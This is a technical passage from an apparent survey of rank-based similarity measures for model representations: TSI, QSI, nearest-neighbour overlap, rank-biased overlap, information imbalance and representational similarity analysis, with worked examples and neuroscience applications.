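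Soares and colleagues doubt that real models would often score far below 1/2. They show by exhaustive computer search that when both models place the points on a line, the lowest possible TSI is 0.13 for five points and 0.17 for six. They conjecture that this minimum approaches 1/2 as the number of points grows, and they expect the same pattern for any distance that satisfies the triangle inequality.

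Two models can disagree on every comparison, giving a TSI of 0, for any number of points. Suppose all of model A's distances lie between 1 and 2, so they satisfy the triangle inequality whatever their order. If model B replaces each distance $d$ with $3 - d$, its distances also lie between 1 and 2, but every comparison is reversed. The same reversal is possible with ordinary vectors if their distances are nearly equal and they have at least as many dimensions as there are points. Two trained models are unlikely to disagree this completely.

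### Comparing separate pairs

Within-anchor rankings only compare pairs that share a point, so they do not compare, for example, how close the cat is to the lynx with how close the lorry is to the bus. The quadruplet similarity index (QSI), also from Soares and colleagues, is the share of comparisons between two separate pairs on which two models agree. Without ties, its chance value is also 1/2.

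TSI and QSI can differ even for four points. Model A places the points on a line at 0, 1, $D$ and $D + 2$, where $D$ is very large. Model B places them at 0, 1, $D$ and $D + 1$. From every anchor, both models rank the other three points in the same order, so TSI is 1. Four points can be split into two pairs in three ways, and in two of these the two pairs' distances differ in A but tie in B, so QSI is 1/3. This result does not depend on the ties, because if B placed the last point at $D + 0.5$, both comparisons would be reversed and QSI would still be 1/3.

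The two indices can differ if one model packs some region of the data more tightly than the other does. Suppose model B draws all the X-rays closer together but leaves the order of distances from every anchor unchanged. TSI stays at 1, but QSI falls if any pair of X-rays that was further apart than a pair of pets is now closer together than that pair.

### Outliers, cost and precision

A corrupted point can affect only the triplets that contain it. Let $c$ be the share of triplets that contain only clean points, and let $S$ be the TSI of the clean points alone. Soares and colleagues prove that the TSI of the whole sample lies between $cS$ and $cS + (1 - c)$. With 20 corrupted points among 1,000, $c$ is 0.94 for TSI and 0.92 for QSI, because each QSI comparison involves four points. If a fifth of the points are corrupted, $c$ falls to about 0.51 for TSI, and two models that agree perfectly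 on the clean points could score close to chance.

The same paper tests robustness by comparing each of two sets of representations with a copy in which 2% of the points have moved in random directions. One set is 1,000 random points in 50 dimensions, and the other is 10,000 CIFAR-10 images as represented by a vision transformer, a common type of image network. TSI stayed near the guaranteed level of about 94% however far the points moved, but the mutual nearest-neighbour score, which measures how many near neighbours two models share, fell almost to 0.

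The choice of similarity function caused most of this collapse. The nearest-neighbour score used the inner product, and a very long vector has a large inner product with almost every point on its side of the origin. With 20 outliers in random directions, about ten are on the same side as any given point, which is enough to fill its list of ten neighbours. When Soares and colleagues switched to Euclidean distance, the nearest-neighbour score stayed near 1. The experiment is better evidence against ranking by inner product than against counting neighbours.

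The sorting method described earlier takes on the order of $N^2 \log N$ steps to compute the exact TSI. Computing QSI takes equally long but needs far more memory, because it sorts all pairwise distances together. For large collections, a random sample of triplets is enough to estimate TSI. With $n$ triplets, the probability that the estimate is off by $\varepsilon$ or more is at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$, the same bound as for the cumulative rank function. About 18,400 triplets therefore give a margin of error of 0.01 with 95% confidence, regardless of the collection's size.

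This margin covers only the error from not checking every triplet in the collection. If the collection is itself a sample, that sampling adds a second error, which checking more triplets cannot reduce. Soares and colleagues bound the probability that TSI on $N$ inputs is off by $\varepsilon$ or more by $2\exp(-2\lfloor N/3 \rfloor \varepsilon^2)$. With 1,000 inputs, the guaranteed 95% margin is 0.074, and a margin of 0.01 requires about 55,000 inputs.

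Nearest-neighbour scores are harder to estimate from part of the data. The usual method is to average the score over random batches. But in a batch of 1,000 from a collection of 10,000, a point's ten nearest neighbours come mostly from its 100 or so nearest in the full collection, so the score covers a wider neighbourhood than it would on the full data. Averaging more batches does not remove this bias. In the paper's tests, the error of the batched nearest-neighbour scores stopped falling as the number of batches grew, while the error of sampled TSI kept falling.

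Soares and colleagues also tracked a vision transformer as it trained on CIFAR-10. TSI between the network and its own final state rose from about 0.5 to 1. TSI between the network and the final state of another network, trained from a different random start, also rose but never reached 1. Any reasonable measure should give this pattern, so the result mainly confirms that TSI works as expected.

A second experiment used three sizes of CLIP, a system trained to match images with text. From smallest to largest, they correctly classify 63.3%, 68.1% and 75.4% of images from the ImageNet collection. The experiment compared the representations of 50,000 images with those of their text labels, using 10 million sampled triplets, and TSI rose with model size. To show that the index is easy to interpret, Soares and colleagues give the example of a score of 0.57, which means that 57% of the comparisons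 match. The corresponding mean tau is 0.14, which is weak agreement.

### Counting shared neighbours

The mutual $k$-nearest-neighbour score is the average share of a point's $k$ nearest neighbours that two models have in common. If $\mathcal{N}_k^A(i)$ is the set of point $i$'s $k$ nearest neighbours in model A, the score is

$$M_k = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{|\mathcal{N}_k^A(i) \cap \mathcal{N}_k^B(i)|}{k}.$$

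*Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) uses this score, with cosine distance, to decide which layers of different language models are similar. Glielmo, Macocco and colleagues (2022) call the score the neighbourhood overlap in their paper on *DADApy*, a software package for analysing high-dimensional data.

Two unrelated models share $k/(N-1)$ of their neighbours on average. With $k = 10$, that is about 1% for 1,000 points but about 10% for 100, so the same score can mean different things in samples of different sizes.

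Soares and colleagues prove that, without ties, TSI is 1 exactly when the mutual nearest-neighbour score $M_k$ is 1 for every $k$ from 1 to $N - 2$. If two models order all points identically from every anchor, then each anchor's $k$ nearest neighbours are the same in both models for every $k$. For the converse, the point in third place from an anchor is the only one that belongs to the three nearest but not to the two nearest. If both of these sets are the same in the two models, so is the point in third place, and the same argument works for every other place.

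When agreement is partial, the scores satisfy an inequality:

$$\mathrm{TSI} \le \frac{1}{\binom{N-1}{2}} \sum_{k=1}^{N-2} k\,M_k.$$

In the five-candidate example, the models share 1, 1, 3 and 3 neighbours for $k$ from 1 to 4, a total of 8. Dividing by the ten pairs gives 0.8, which here equals the share of pairs in the same order. In general the right-hand side can be larger.

The weights in this average grow with $k$. Among 1,000 points, neighbourhoods of ten or fewer carry only 0.01% of the total weight, while neighbourhoods of more than 500 carry three quarters. A high TSI therefore requires agreement about large neighbourhoods but gives almost no information about agreement on the smallest ones.

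The mutual nearest-neighbour score has a sharp cut-off. When $k = 10$, a point ranked 10th in one model and 11th in the other counts as a miss, just as if the second model had ranked it last. Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues (2025), in *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations*, attribute the low scores often found in such comparisons to this cut-off. They compared how DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, represents English sentences and their Italian translations. Even in the best layers, the neighbourhood overlap reached only about 0.4, which in their view understates the agreement.

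Ties can also leave the nearest-neighbour score undefined. In the CLIP experiment, all images with the same label have the same text representation. Each of the 50,000 images therefore has 49 others tied for nearest by text, so its ten nearest neighbours are not unique. TSI is hardly affected, because two random images share a label only about 0.1% of the time.

### Variants that use order

The $k$-NN Jaccard similarity divides the number of shared neighbours by the number of points that appear in either list. If the two lists share $m$ of $k$ neighbours, the result is $m/(2k - m)$. For one anchor, this is the overlap $m/k$ on a different scale. But for the same mean overlap, the mean Jaccard similarity is higher when agreement is concentrated at some anchors. If two models share five of ten neighbours at every anchor, the mean overlap is 0.5 and the mean Jaccard similarity is 0.33. If they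 share all ten at half the anchors and none at the others, both means are 0.5.

Neither score depends on the order within the lists. Rank similarity, which *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark of similarity measures, credits to Wang and colleagues (2022), does take it into account. As Klabunde and colleagues describe it, each shared neighbour has a weight based on its ranks. A neighbour with ranks $r$ and $r'$ in the two models contributes

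$$\frac{2}{(1 + |r - r'|)(r + r')},$$

and a final rescaling limits the score to 1. The first factor in the denominator penalises a difference in position, and the second reduces the influence of neighbours further down. A neighbour in first place in both lists contributes 1, one in tenth place in both contributes 0.1, and one that moves from first to second contributes 1/3.

Rank-biased overlap, introduced by Webber and colleagues (2010), comes from research on search engines and has no fixed cut-off. Let $A_d$ be the share of the top $d$ items that two rankings have in common. In the five-candidate example, $A_1$ to $A_5$ are 1, 1/2, 1, 3/4 and 1. Rank-biased overlap is a weighted average over all depths:

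$$\mathrm{RBO}(p) = (1 - p) \sum_{d=1}^{\infty} p^{\,d-1} A_d.$$

The parameter $p$, called the persistence, controls how quickly the weights decline. The average depth is $1/(1-p)$, so $p = 0.9$ suits comparisons of roughly the top 10 results and $p = 0.99$ suits comparisons of the top 100. Moving a point from 10th to 11th place now lowers the score only slightly. The user still has to decide how far down the ranking matters.

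### Does one model's ranking predict the other's?

All the measures so far are symmetric: comparing A with B gives the same score as comparing B with A. The information imbalance of Glielmo and colleagues depends on the direction. For each anchor, one finds the nearest neighbour in model A, looks up its rank in model B, and then averages over anchors:

$$\Delta(A \to B) = \frac{2}{N} \cdot \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} r_B\big(i, \mathrm{nn}_A(i)\big),$$

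where $\mathrm{nn}_A(i)$ is point $i$'s nearest neighbour in A and $r_B$ is a rank in B. Low values mean that A's nearest neighbours are also near in B. If the models are unrelated, the mean rank is about $N/2$ and $\Delta$ is about 1. It can go above 1 if points that are close in A tend to be far apart in B, with a maximum of nearly 2. In the terms of the cumulative rank function, $\Delta$ is about twice the average of $1 - F_B(x, y)$, where $y$ is the nearest neighbour of $x$ in A.

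Acevedo and colleagues use a parabola to show how one model's neighbours can predict another's without the reverse being true. Suppose model A represents each input by a number $x$ between −1 and 1, and model B represents it by $x^2$. Two inputs that are close in A are also close in B, so $\Delta(A \to B)$ is near 0. But inputs at 0.7 and −0.7 are far apart in A and coincide in B. If $x$ is uniformly distributed, the nearest neighbour in B has the opposite sign half the time. In those cases, on average two thirds of the data are closer to the anchor in A than that neighbour is. The mean rank in A is therefore about $N/3$, and $\Delta(B \to A)$ is about 0.67.

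Glielmo and colleagues tested the measure on points from a three-dimensional Gaussian distribution, with a spread along $z$ one tenth as large as along $x$ and $y$. They then compared distances that use different subsets of the coordinates:

| Distances compared | Information imbalance | Relationship |
|---|---|---|
| $xyz$ and $xy$ | Low in both directions | Nearly equivalent |
| $x$ and $y$ | About 1 in both directions | Independent |
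| $xyz$ and $x$ | Low from $xyz$ to $x$, high in reverse | One contains the other |

In the third comparison, two points that are close in all three coordinates must be close in $x$, but points close in $x$ can be far apart in $y$. The remaining case, partial overlap, appeared in data with four coordinates of equal spread. Distances based on two sets of three coordinates, with two in common, gave intermediate values that were equal in both directions.

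Acevedo and colleagues ran similar tests alongside the symmetric measures. In one, they drew 2,500 Gaussian vectors with ten entries, passed them through a random linear map and added noise. The maps kept between one and all ten directions. The originals predicted the neighbours of their noisy copies better than the copies predicted those of the originals. CKA, RSA and neighbourhood overlap tracked the overall loss of similarity but, because they are symmetric, could not show which set predicted the other better.

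Another test compared a vector of 100 entries with a shorter vector containing only some of them. Information imbalance distinguished the cases better when the shorter vector kept few entries, while neighbourhood overlap did better when the shorter vector kept most of them. When the full vector had 100,000 entries, the gap between the two directions became small. So when representations have very many dimensions, a small gap is weak evidence that neither contains more information than the other.

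A model can appear more informative under this measure because it records useful detail, or because it records irrelevant detail that the other model discards. In the Gaussian test, $y$ is independent of $x$, so adding it to $x$ is the same as adding a random number to each representation, yet the measure still ranks $xy$ as more informative than $x$. Acevedo and colleagues find that DeepSeek-V3's later layers predict the neighbours in a much smaller model, Llama3-8b, far better than the reverse, but this result alone does not show whether useful or irrelevant detail is responsible.

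The link to information theory is also loose unless $\Delta$ is small. A theorem bounds $\Delta$ from below by a quantity that depends on how much closeness in A reveals about distances in B. *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues, 2025) calculates this bound for two correlated Gaussian variables. With no correlation, the bound is about 0.74, while $\Delta$ is 1. As the correlation approaches 1 or −1, both go to 0.

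### Which part of the ranking counts?

Suppose model A ranks 999 points from one anchor, and model B changes that ranking in one of several ways. The expected scores are:

| Change in model B | Share of pairs in the same order (TSI for one anchor) | Shared among 10 nearest | RBO ($p = 0.9$) | $\Delta(A \to B)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.002 |
| Places 1–10 swapped with places 11–20 | 0.9998 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
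| Nearest 100 shuffled | 0.995 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Nearest 10 kept, all others shuffled | 0.51 | 1 | 0.86 | 0.002 |
| All shuffled | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |

The third and fourth rows show nearly opposite results. If B shuffles the nearest 100 points, the share of pairs in the same order hardly changes, because only 1% of all pairs lie within that group. If B keeps the nearest ten and shuffles everything else, the share is close to chance, but two of the nearest-neighbour scores are perfect.

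Distant points dominate whole-ranking scores, including the difference scores and Spearman's rho, because there are so many of them. Of the 498,501 pairs in this ranking, only 45 consist of two points from the nearest ten. Information imbalance, by contrast, depends on a single neighbour per anchor, so it cannot distinguish the first row from the fourth. In the second row, the overlap is 0 even though B moves each of the nearest ten points by only ten places, so an overlap of 0 does not necessarily mean the models are unrelated.

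Sometimes we want to know whether two models agree about distant points. Soares and colleagues describe three tight clusters, the third of which starts near the first and moves until it is near the second. Each point's nearest neighbours still belong to its own cluster, so a mutual nearest-neighbour score with $k$ just below the cluster size remains 1. But every triplet with one point in each cluster is reversed. If the clusters are large and equal in size, these make up about two ninths of all triplets, so TSI is at most about 0.78.

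The same paper constructs a case where the neighbour score does not detect a local change. Two clusters are very far apart, and model B shuffles the points within one of them. If $k$ is one less than the cluster size, each point's neighbours are the rest of its cluster, whatever their order, so the score is again 1. For large clusters shuffled at random, TSI falls to about 0.88. A smaller $k$ would reveal the change here, but not in the three-cluster case.

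### Tracing a model's output to its training data

In some applications, only the top of the ranking matters. One is output tracing, the search for the training documents that influenced a language model's output. A person can read perhaps a few dozen documents, so the order of the remaining thousands is irrelevant.

Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior*, compare two ways of finding such documents. BM25, which takes little compute, scores a document by the words it shares with the prompt and response, giving rare words more weight. The other method takes more compute and estimates the document's influence, meaning how much the model's response would change if the document had not been in the training data. The prompt and response serve as the anchor, and the two scoring methods replace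 the two models.

The study covers six language models with up to 1.7 billion parameters, 100 prompts and 100,000 training documents. For one prompt on the model OLMo2-1B, estimating the influence of all the documents took about an hour on 16 graphics processors.

Anders and colleagues reject Spearman's rho because it does not emphasize the top ranks and because large rank changes near the bottom dominate it. With 100,000 documents, only about one pair in a million has both documents in the top 100. They report agreement at fixed depths instead, and use rank-biased overlap to compare prompts.

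For OLMo2-1B, the two methods share 11% of their top 100 documents, whereas unrelated rankings would share 0.1%. Agreement varies between prompts, from almost complete to none. For a prompt about opening locked doors, BM25 put an irrelevant document about Scrum, a method of managing software projects, in third place, while the influence method ranked it 9,772nd.

To look for a direction, the study takes the top 100 documents from one method and checks how many fall within a larger top group from the other:

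| Size of the larger group | BM25's top 100 found in the influence ranking | Influence's top 100 found in the BM25 ranking | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 34% | 28% | 1% |
| 20,000 | about 80% | about 65% | 20% |

The influence ranking thus predicts BM25's top documents better than BM25 predicts the most influential ones. The same is true for the other models, except that the difference disappears for Gemma3-1B at depths beyond 5,000. Agreement also depends on the quality of the influence estimate. With an estimate based only on gradients, which takes less compute, the overlap in the top 100 falls from 11% to 1%.

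Anders and colleagues propose using the asymmetry to save computation, by finding candidates with BM25 and ranking only those by influence. To support this, they mix BM25's top 100 documents with 100 random ones and show that influence scores separate the two groups fairly well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.83 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation). BM25 scores are worse at separating the most influential documents from random ones, with an area of 0.63.

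The first figure shows that influence scores can identify documents chosen by BM25. But a filter has to keep the documents that influence would have ranked highest, and the results for that are much less encouraging. A BM25 filter that keeps 1,000 documents would lose 72% of the 100 most influential ones, and one that keeps 20,000 would still lose about 35%.

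## How does rank agreement relate to representational similarity analysis?

Most of the measures so far rank points around one anchor at a time. Neuroscientists more often rank all pairs of inputs in a single list, using representational similarity analysis (RSA). Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) proposed RSA in *Representational similarity analysis* to connect three branches of neuroscience: recording brain activity, measuring behaviour and building computational models. RSA with Spearman's rho uses the same distances as the within-anchor scores, but two models can agree perfectly from every anchor and still disagree when all pairs are ranked together.

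### From responses to a matrix of dissimilarities

A brain scanner records one number for each voxel, a small block of tissue, and no voxel has a known counterpart among the units of a computer model. Like the measures above, RSA therefore compares relations between stimuli:

1. Present the same stimuli to both systems and record each system's response to each stimulus.
2. Within each system, compute the dissimilarity between the responses to every pair of stimuli.
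3. Arrange these numbers in a table, the representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM).
4. Compare the two RDMs, usually with a correlation.

*A Python Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (van den Bosch, Golan and colleagues, 2025) explains that the approach draws on an older idea from psychology called second-order isomorphism. The relations among mental representations may mirror the relations among the things they represent, even though a representation of a cat need not resemble a cat.

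For four photographs, a model's RDM might look like this:

| | cat | lynx | lorry | bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **cat** | 0 | 101 | 103 | 105 |
| **lynx** | 101 | 0 | 106 | 104 |
| **lorry** | 103 | 106 | 0 | 102 |
| **bus** | 105 | 104 | 102 | 0 |

Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013) describe the RDM as showing which distinctions between stimuli a population of neurons preserves and which it does not. Each row contains the distances from one anchor, so a cumulative rank function ranks each row separately. RSA instead puts all $N(N-1)/2$ entries on one side of the diagonal, for $N$ stimuli, into one list for each model. *ReSi* describes RSA in a general form, with an inner function that compares two responses and an outer function that compares the two lists. Spearman RSA uses Spearman's rho as the outer function.

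Course slides from the US National Institute of Mental Health warn against including the diagonal when correlating two RDMs. Its zeros are the smallest entries in both matrices, so they add agreement that has nothing to do with the systems. With ten stimuli and two unrelated RDMs, correlating the full matrices gives an average Spearman's rho of 0.27 instead of 0. Counting an anchor as its own neighbour causes the same error.

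### Why neuroscientists often compare ranks

The distances in a brain's RDM depend on how strong and clean the recorded signal is, which varies between people and between sessions. A model can therefore seldom predict their exact size. rsatoolbox's *Comparing RDMs*, part of the documentation for the software that van den Bosch and colleagues describe, orders the alternatives by how much they require of a model:

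| Comparison of RDMs | Changes to one RDM that leave the score the same |
|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | Multiplying all dissimilarities by a positive constant |
| Pearson correlation | The same, and adding a constant to all of them |
| Rank correlation | Any strictly increasing function of the dissimilarities |

The NIMH slides recommend rank correlation by default because a dissimilarity of 4 means twice as much as a dissimilarity of 2 only if the features behind a response add up linearly and the scanner's signal is also linear. In workshop slides on RSA, Kriegeskorte (2015) argues more narrowly that ranks can help when measurement errors might distort a linear relationship.

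#### Models that predict ties

Many hypotheses in neuroscience predict only categories. A model might predict that two animals are alike, two vehicles are alike, and an animal and a vehicle differ. Its RDM then has just two values, so many of its entries are tied.

Standard Spearman correlation favours such models. Suppose the data rank four dissimilarities 1, 2, 3, 4. A detailed model predicts 2, 1, 3, 4. It separates the small dissimilarities from the large ones correctly, then gets one of the two remaining comparisons right and the other wrong, as a coin toss would on average. A categorical model separates small from large equally well and predicts ties for the rest:

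| Model | Predicted ranks | Spearman's ρ | τ-b | ρ-a | τ-a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 2, 1, 3, 4 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Categorical | 1.5, 1.5, 3.5, 3.5 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.67 |

Spearman's rho and tau-b give the categorical model a higher score for predicting ties instead of an order. According to Kriegeskorte's slides, both coefficients, and even Pearson's, can be higher for a model that predicts ties for the difficult comparisons than for the model that generated the data.

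Tau-a, the uncorrected version of Kendall's tau, gives a tied pair the score that a guess would get on average. Rho-a is the average of Spearman's rho over all ways of breaking the ties at random. With mid-ranks $x_i$ and $y_i$ for $n$ dissimilarities, it has a direct formula:

$$\rho_a = \frac{12\sum_i x_i y_i}{n^3 - n} - \frac{3(n+1)}{n-1}.$$

For the categorical model, the sum is 29, so $\rho_a = 5.8 - 5 = 0.8$. The documentation now recommends rho-a because it is much faster to compute than tau-a.

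Goodman and Kruskal's gamma, which some statisticians prefer for tied data, would give the categorical model a perfect score of 1, so it is a poor way to choose between a model that predicts ties and a more detailed one. For two trained networks, whose distances rarely tie, rho-a nearly always equals ordinary Spearman's rho.

### Correcting distances for noise

Measurement noise makes patterns look further apart than they are. Suppose the true patterns for two stimuli are $a$ and $b$, each with $P$ channels, and each measurement adds independent noise $e$ or $f$ with variance $\sigma^2$ per channel. On average,

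$$E\,\|(a + e) - (b + f)\|^2 = \|a - b\|^2 + 2P\sigma^2.$$

Ranking distances does not protect against noise that differs from pair to pair. With 100 channels and a noise variance of 0.1, noise adds 20 to every squared distance, so true values of 5 and 8 become 25 and 28 and keep their order. But if the noise variance for the first pair is 0.12, its squared distance becomes 29 and the order reverses. Correlated noise can also change the order, because noise that two patterns share cancels in the subtraction and makes them look too close.

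The problem is particularly serious in functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through blood oxygen. The usual procedure estimates activity patterns by linear regression and then compares them. *Representational structure or task structure?* (Cai, Schuck and colleagues, 2019) shows that this procedure introduces false structure into the similarity matrix.

The usual remedy is a cross-validated distance, which requires at least two separate measurements of each stimulus. Let $a_1$ and $b_1$ be the measured patterns from one session, and $a_2$ and $b_2$ those from another. Instead of squaring one difference, we take the inner product of the two:

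$$(a_1 - b_1) \cdot (a_2 - b_2).$$

If the noise in the two sessions is independent, it averages out, and the expected value is the true squared distance. Individual estimates can be negative when the true distance is near zero. Van den Bosch and colleagues advise keeping the negative values, because removing them or setting them to zero would bring back the bias. The "crossnobis" distance, common in fMRI, also gives less weight to noisy channels.

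Comparisons between a network and a brain need this correction, but comparisons between two networks rarely do, because a trained network normally returns the same vector each time it processes the same input.

### The noise ceiling

Even a correct model of a brain region cannot match every person's RDM perfectly, because the measurements are noisy and people differ. The noise ceiling estimates the score the correct model would achieve. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) provides MATLAB tools for such analyses, and *Statistical Inference on Representational Geometries* (Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues, 2021) explains how to bound the ceiling from above and below.

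The upper bound is the average score of the RDM that best fits all the subjects. For Pearson correlation, this RDM is the average of the subjects' RDMs after scaling each to the same variance. No model can score higher, but the bound is too high because the average includes noise from the same data it is scored on. The lower bound is found by fitting the best RDM to some of the subjects and scoring it on the others.

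Suppose the ceiling runs from 0.38 to 0.45. A model that scores 0.40 is within that range, so there are no grounds for rejecting it on these data, even though it may look weak. Finding its remaining faults would take more data. If the ceiling were 0.9, the same score would fall far short of it.

A comparison between two networks can have a similar reference level. Lin (2023), in *Topological Representational Similarity Analysis in Brains and Beyond*, trained ten copies of a network from different random starting points and treated each copy as the equivalent of a human subject. If copies of one architecture agree with each other only to a rho of 0.8, a rho of 0.75 with another architecture is close to the highest we could expect.

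### Would the result hold for other subjects and stimuli?

A common way to compare two models of a brain region is to score both on each subject's data and run a t-test on the differences. Schütt and colleagues point out that this test supports conclusions about new subjects who see the same stimuli, but does not show that the better model would also score higher on other stimuli.

Resampling whole stimuli with replacement gives an estimate of the uncertainty from the choice of stimuli. As in the bootstrap over inputs described earlier, comparisons between copies of the same stimulus have to be left out. *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, the later published version of the work, leaves them out.

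Resampling subjects and stimuli together overstates the uncertainty. Let the true variance of a score be $S + C + E$, where $S$ comes from the choice of subjects, $C$ from the choice of stimuli, and $E$ from measurement noise and interactions between the two. Resampling only subjects gives about $S + E$, and resampling only stimuli gives about $C + E$. Resampling both gives about $S + C + 3E$, because the noise enters once through each factor and once more through their combination. The three results can be combined to remove the excess:

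$$2(S + E) + 2(C + E) - (S + C + 3E) = S + C + E.$$

If $S$, $C$ and $E$ are 1, 2 and 3, the uncorrected variance is 12 and the corrected variance is 6. In simulations by Schütt and colleagues, the tests' false-positive rate stayed at or below the intended 5%, except in bootstrap tests with fewer than 20 subjects.

### What the current toolbox recommends

Van den Bosch and colleagues no longer treat rank correlation as the general default. Their advice depends on whether the models predict the relative sizes of dissimilarities or only their order, whether the errors are independent and equally large for all stimuli, and whether the experiment has repeated measurements:

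| Models predict | Errors independent and equal? | Repeated measurements? | Recommended distance and comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order only | Yes | Either | Mahalanobis distance, rho-a |
| Order only | No | Yes | Crossnobis distance, rho-a |
| Relative sizes | Yes | No | Mahalanobis distance, linear CKA |
| Relative sizes | Yes | Yes | Crossnobis with whitened cosine, or Mahalanobis with whitened Pearson |
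| Relative sizes | No | Yes | Crossnobis distance, whitened cosine |
| Either | No | No | None: change the experiment |

The Mahalanobis distance is a Euclidean distance that gives less weight to noisy channels. "Whitened" comparisons account for correlated errors between RDM entries that share a stimulus. For example, an error in the measured pattern for the cat affects every entry in the cat's row. Under simple assumptions about the noise, the whitened cosine is equivalent to linear CKA.

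Sizes are preferred to ranks because they give more statistical power, meaning a better chance of detecting a real difference between two models. Ranks discard information, which matters for neural data because they are scarce and noisy. With two trained networks, noise is rarely a problem and inputs are plentiful, so the main consideration is whether the sizes are comparable between the networks. They may not be if one is a text-embedding model whose cosines nearly all lie between 0.7 and 1.

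### One ranking of all pairs, or one for each anchor?

Suppose model A has the distances in the RDM above. Model B has the same distances, but with three swaps: cat–lynx with lorry–bus, cat–lorry with lynx–bus, and cat–bus with lynx–lorry.

| Pair | Distance in A | Distance in B | Rank in A | Rank in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat–lynx | 101 | 102 | 1 | 2 |
| lorry–bus | 102 | 101 | 2 | 1 |
| cat–lorry | 103 | 104 | 3 | 4 |
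| lynx–bus | 104 | 103 | 4 | 3 |
| cat–bus | 105 | 106 | 5 | 6 |
| lynx–lorry | 106 | 105 | 6 | 5 |

Because the distances are all nearly equal, four points in ordinary three-dimensional space can have them, arranged as a slightly irregular tetrahedron.

From each anchor, both models give the same order:

| Anchor | Nearest | Second | Furthest |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | lynx | lorry | bus |
| lynx | cat | bus | lorry |
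| lorry | bus | cat | lynx |
| bus | lorry | lynx | cat |

The two cumulative rank functions are identical, so the within-anchor rho is 1 for every anchor, and so is TSI. In the pooled ranking every pair moves by one place. The squared differences add up to 6, so

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 6}{6(6^2 - 1)} = 1 - \frac{36}{210} \approx 0.83.$$

QSI compares only pairs that have no photograph in common. The models rank the pairs differently in all three such comparisons, so QSI is 0. The cosine similarity of the two lists of distances is 0.99995, because every distance is a little over 100 in both models. This is why van den Bosch and colleagues advise against using cosine similarity for distances that noise has inflated by a constant.

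Soares and colleagues prove how the three kinds of comparison fit together. Let $\tau$ be Kendall's tau between the two pooled lists. Without ties,

$$\frac{1 + \tau}{2} = \frac{4}{N+1}\,\mathrm{TSI} + \frac{N-3}{N+1}\,\mathrm{QSI}.$$

The weights are the shares of comparisons that do and do not have a point in common. With four points, 12 of the 15 comparisons share a point, so the right-hand side is $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0 = 0.8$, and tau is 0.6. The share of comparisons with a common point falls to 4% with 100 points and 0.4% with 1,000, so on a large data set RSA with Kendall's tau is almost the same as QSI.

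The two kinds of comparison are still closely related, because within-anchor comparisons can form chains. If the cat is closer to the lynx than to the lorry, and the lorry is closer to the cat than to the bus, then the cat–lynx distance must be smaller than the lorry–bus distance, although no single anchor compares them. The four-point example contains no such chain between separate pairs. Any set of five or more points without ties contains at least one, so two models with a TSI of 1 cannot have a QSI of 0.

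#### What pooling adds

Like QSI, a pooled ranking is sensitive to differences in how tightly two models pack a region of the data. We can quantify this with the earlier case, in which model B draws the X-rays closer together, using a large collection with equal numbers of pets and X-rays. In model A, distances among X-rays cover the same range as distances among pets. Model B shrinks the distances among X-rays until every pair is closer together than any pair of pets. All other distances are the same in both models, and every pet is further from every X-ray than any two pets are from each other.

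TSI is still 1. One in eight comparisons is between a pair of pets and a pair of X-rays, and the models disagree on half of these, so QSI is about 0.94. The pooled rho is also about 0.94.

Whether the change matters depends on the purpose. It might mean that model B distinguishes X-rays poorly, which a neuroscientist comparing two brain regions would want to know, or it might be a harmless difference in scale. A pooled rho of 0.94 alone does not show where the models disagree, since small errors scattered over all the data could produce the same score. A TSI of 1 with a QSI of 0.94 narrows the disagreement to comparisons between separate pairs.

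#### Points that are far from everything

Suppose 10% of the inputs are corrupted images, which both models place far from all normal images and even further from each other. Apart from this, the two models' distances are unrelated. From every anchor, the corrupted images come last in both models. This alone gives a mean within-anchor rho of 0.27. The pooled rho is higher, at 0.46, because corrupted images make up 10% of the points but appear in 19% of the pairs, and all of these pairs come after the pairs of normal images in both lists.

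Ranking within anchors thus reduces the effect of remote points without removing it. One can check for this effect by recomputing both scores without the most remote points.

Lin questions more generally whether distinctions among large distances matter. Once two stimuli are far enough apart for a brain to tell them apart almost perfectly, additional distance makes little difference. Stimuli that are very close are all practically indistinguishable. Lin's method sets distances below a lower threshold to 0 and those above an upper threshold to 1, and scales those in between linearly. In tests of identifying a network's layers across the ten copies, versions that kept mostly neighbourhood relations did about as well as versions that kept more of the geometry. Pooled and within-anchor rankings both have the opposite effect, because they space all distances evenly, including those among the most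 remote pairs.

#### When to use which

A search system ranks documents by their similarity to a query. It needs to compare similarities across queries only if it applies a single cut-off to all of them. Within-anchor scores therefore suit most retrieval problems. They also suit models whose similarity scale varies from region to region for reasons that do not matter to the user.

Some experiments on human perception also produce within-anchor data. *Ordinal Characterization of Similarity Judgments* (2023) analyses judgments in which people see a reference stimulus and decide which of two others is more like it. A model's triplets can be compared directly with these judgments. Building a full RDM from the judgments requires counting choices over many trials or fitting a model that places the stimuli in a space, which adds assumptions.

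Pooled rankings are the better choice when a hypothesis compares pairs that don't share an anchor. For example, the hypothesis that a brain region represents faces as more alike than houses compares face–face distances with house–house distances, which never share an anchor. However, pooling assumes that distances from different parts of the data are on a common scale. If the similarity function does not provide one, a low pooled score may reflect only the lack of a common scale.

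### A fixed set of stimuli or a sample?

RSA experiments often use hand-picked stimuli, such as equal numbers of faces, animals, tools and houses, but the cumulative rank function is defined for a data distribution. On a hand-picked set, its values are shares of that set and do not estimate shares of all the images a person or model might encounter. Doubling the number of faces changes the values even though both systems stay the same.

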